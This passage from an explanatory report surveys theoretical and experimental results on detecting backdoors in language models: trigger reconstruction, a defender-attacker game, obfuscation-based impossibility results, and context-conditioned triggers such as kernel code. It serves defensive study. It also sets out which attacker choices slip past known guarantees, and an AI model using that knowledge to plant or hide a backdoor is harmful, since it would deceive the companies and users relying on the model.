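With the secret calculation, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. No test produced a working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

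The proof applies to language models of any size, but it assumes the defender already has triggered examples. Kaneko states that it concerns reconstructing the trigger condition, not discovering that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger. A defender who knows the payload can already check any single input by running the suspect model on it, so reconstructing the condition adds little. The hard part is getting the triggered examples, which access to the weights doesn't provide.

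One of Kaneko's experiments tested how well a defender can identify a trigger without being given labelled examples. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together, and the payload was a known sentence. An existing trigger-inversion tool proposed inputs, and the suspect model's answers served as the labels. For triggers of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender generally needed more, and for ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

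The proof also does not cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The proof is therefore more useful to a company that trains on scraped data than to one that downloads a finished model.

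### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can catch a trigger as it arrives, even if the attacker may modify the model in any way. They define a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that source.
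3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by relearning the function. The defender collects the received function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs and uses them to predict its output on the input in question. If *ε* is small, the sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the prediction should match the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the received function's actual output.

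The defender's best chance of winning is never below one half and is roughly 1 − *cdε*, where *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "yes if the number is at least *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label, but none of them labels 3 "yes" and 5 "no".

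A rarer trigger is therefore harder to find by sampling but easier to recognise in this game, because it makes the altered function more unusual. This is of little help for a large language model, since *d* is probably enormous and *ε* would have to be far smaller than 1/*d*.

With realistic computing power, whether a defender can detect a backdoor depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for some decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and an exception that covers very few inputs usually needs an unusually long series. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, the defender only has to count the questions used to classify an input.

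If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size. A language model's calculations can be written as such a circuit, so this result rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible model. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces models that resist defence, and Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof.

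The positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose everything, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender would have no basis for calling either one normal. A real attacker who targets one company's repository chooses the trigger, so these guarantees don't apply to that attack.

### Conditions that come up in ordinary use

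The cryptographic theorems are least relevant to context-conditioned triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, or accuracy tests would expose it. A backdoor that activates on kernel code does not meet this requirement when people test the model on kernel code.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor in training data from a naturally occurring pattern without assumptions about how the data is structured. If half of one company's files turn off certificate checks, an attacker may have planted that code, or the company's programmers may routinely write it. For trained models, *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves that no detector can work against every attacker without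 some knowledge of the attack, unless the set of possible data values is very small. Neither result rules out detectors for particular attacks.

Kaneko's tests of triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns are the closest measurements for triggers with no fixed string. The defender missed or wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of inputs, even with thousands of labelled examples and a fixed sentence to look for as the payload. No such test exists for a code model triggered by a repository, topic or date. Examples of these triggers might be easier to collect than examples of a secret string, because a defender who suspects that kernel code is the trigger can download thousands of kernel files and run the model on each.
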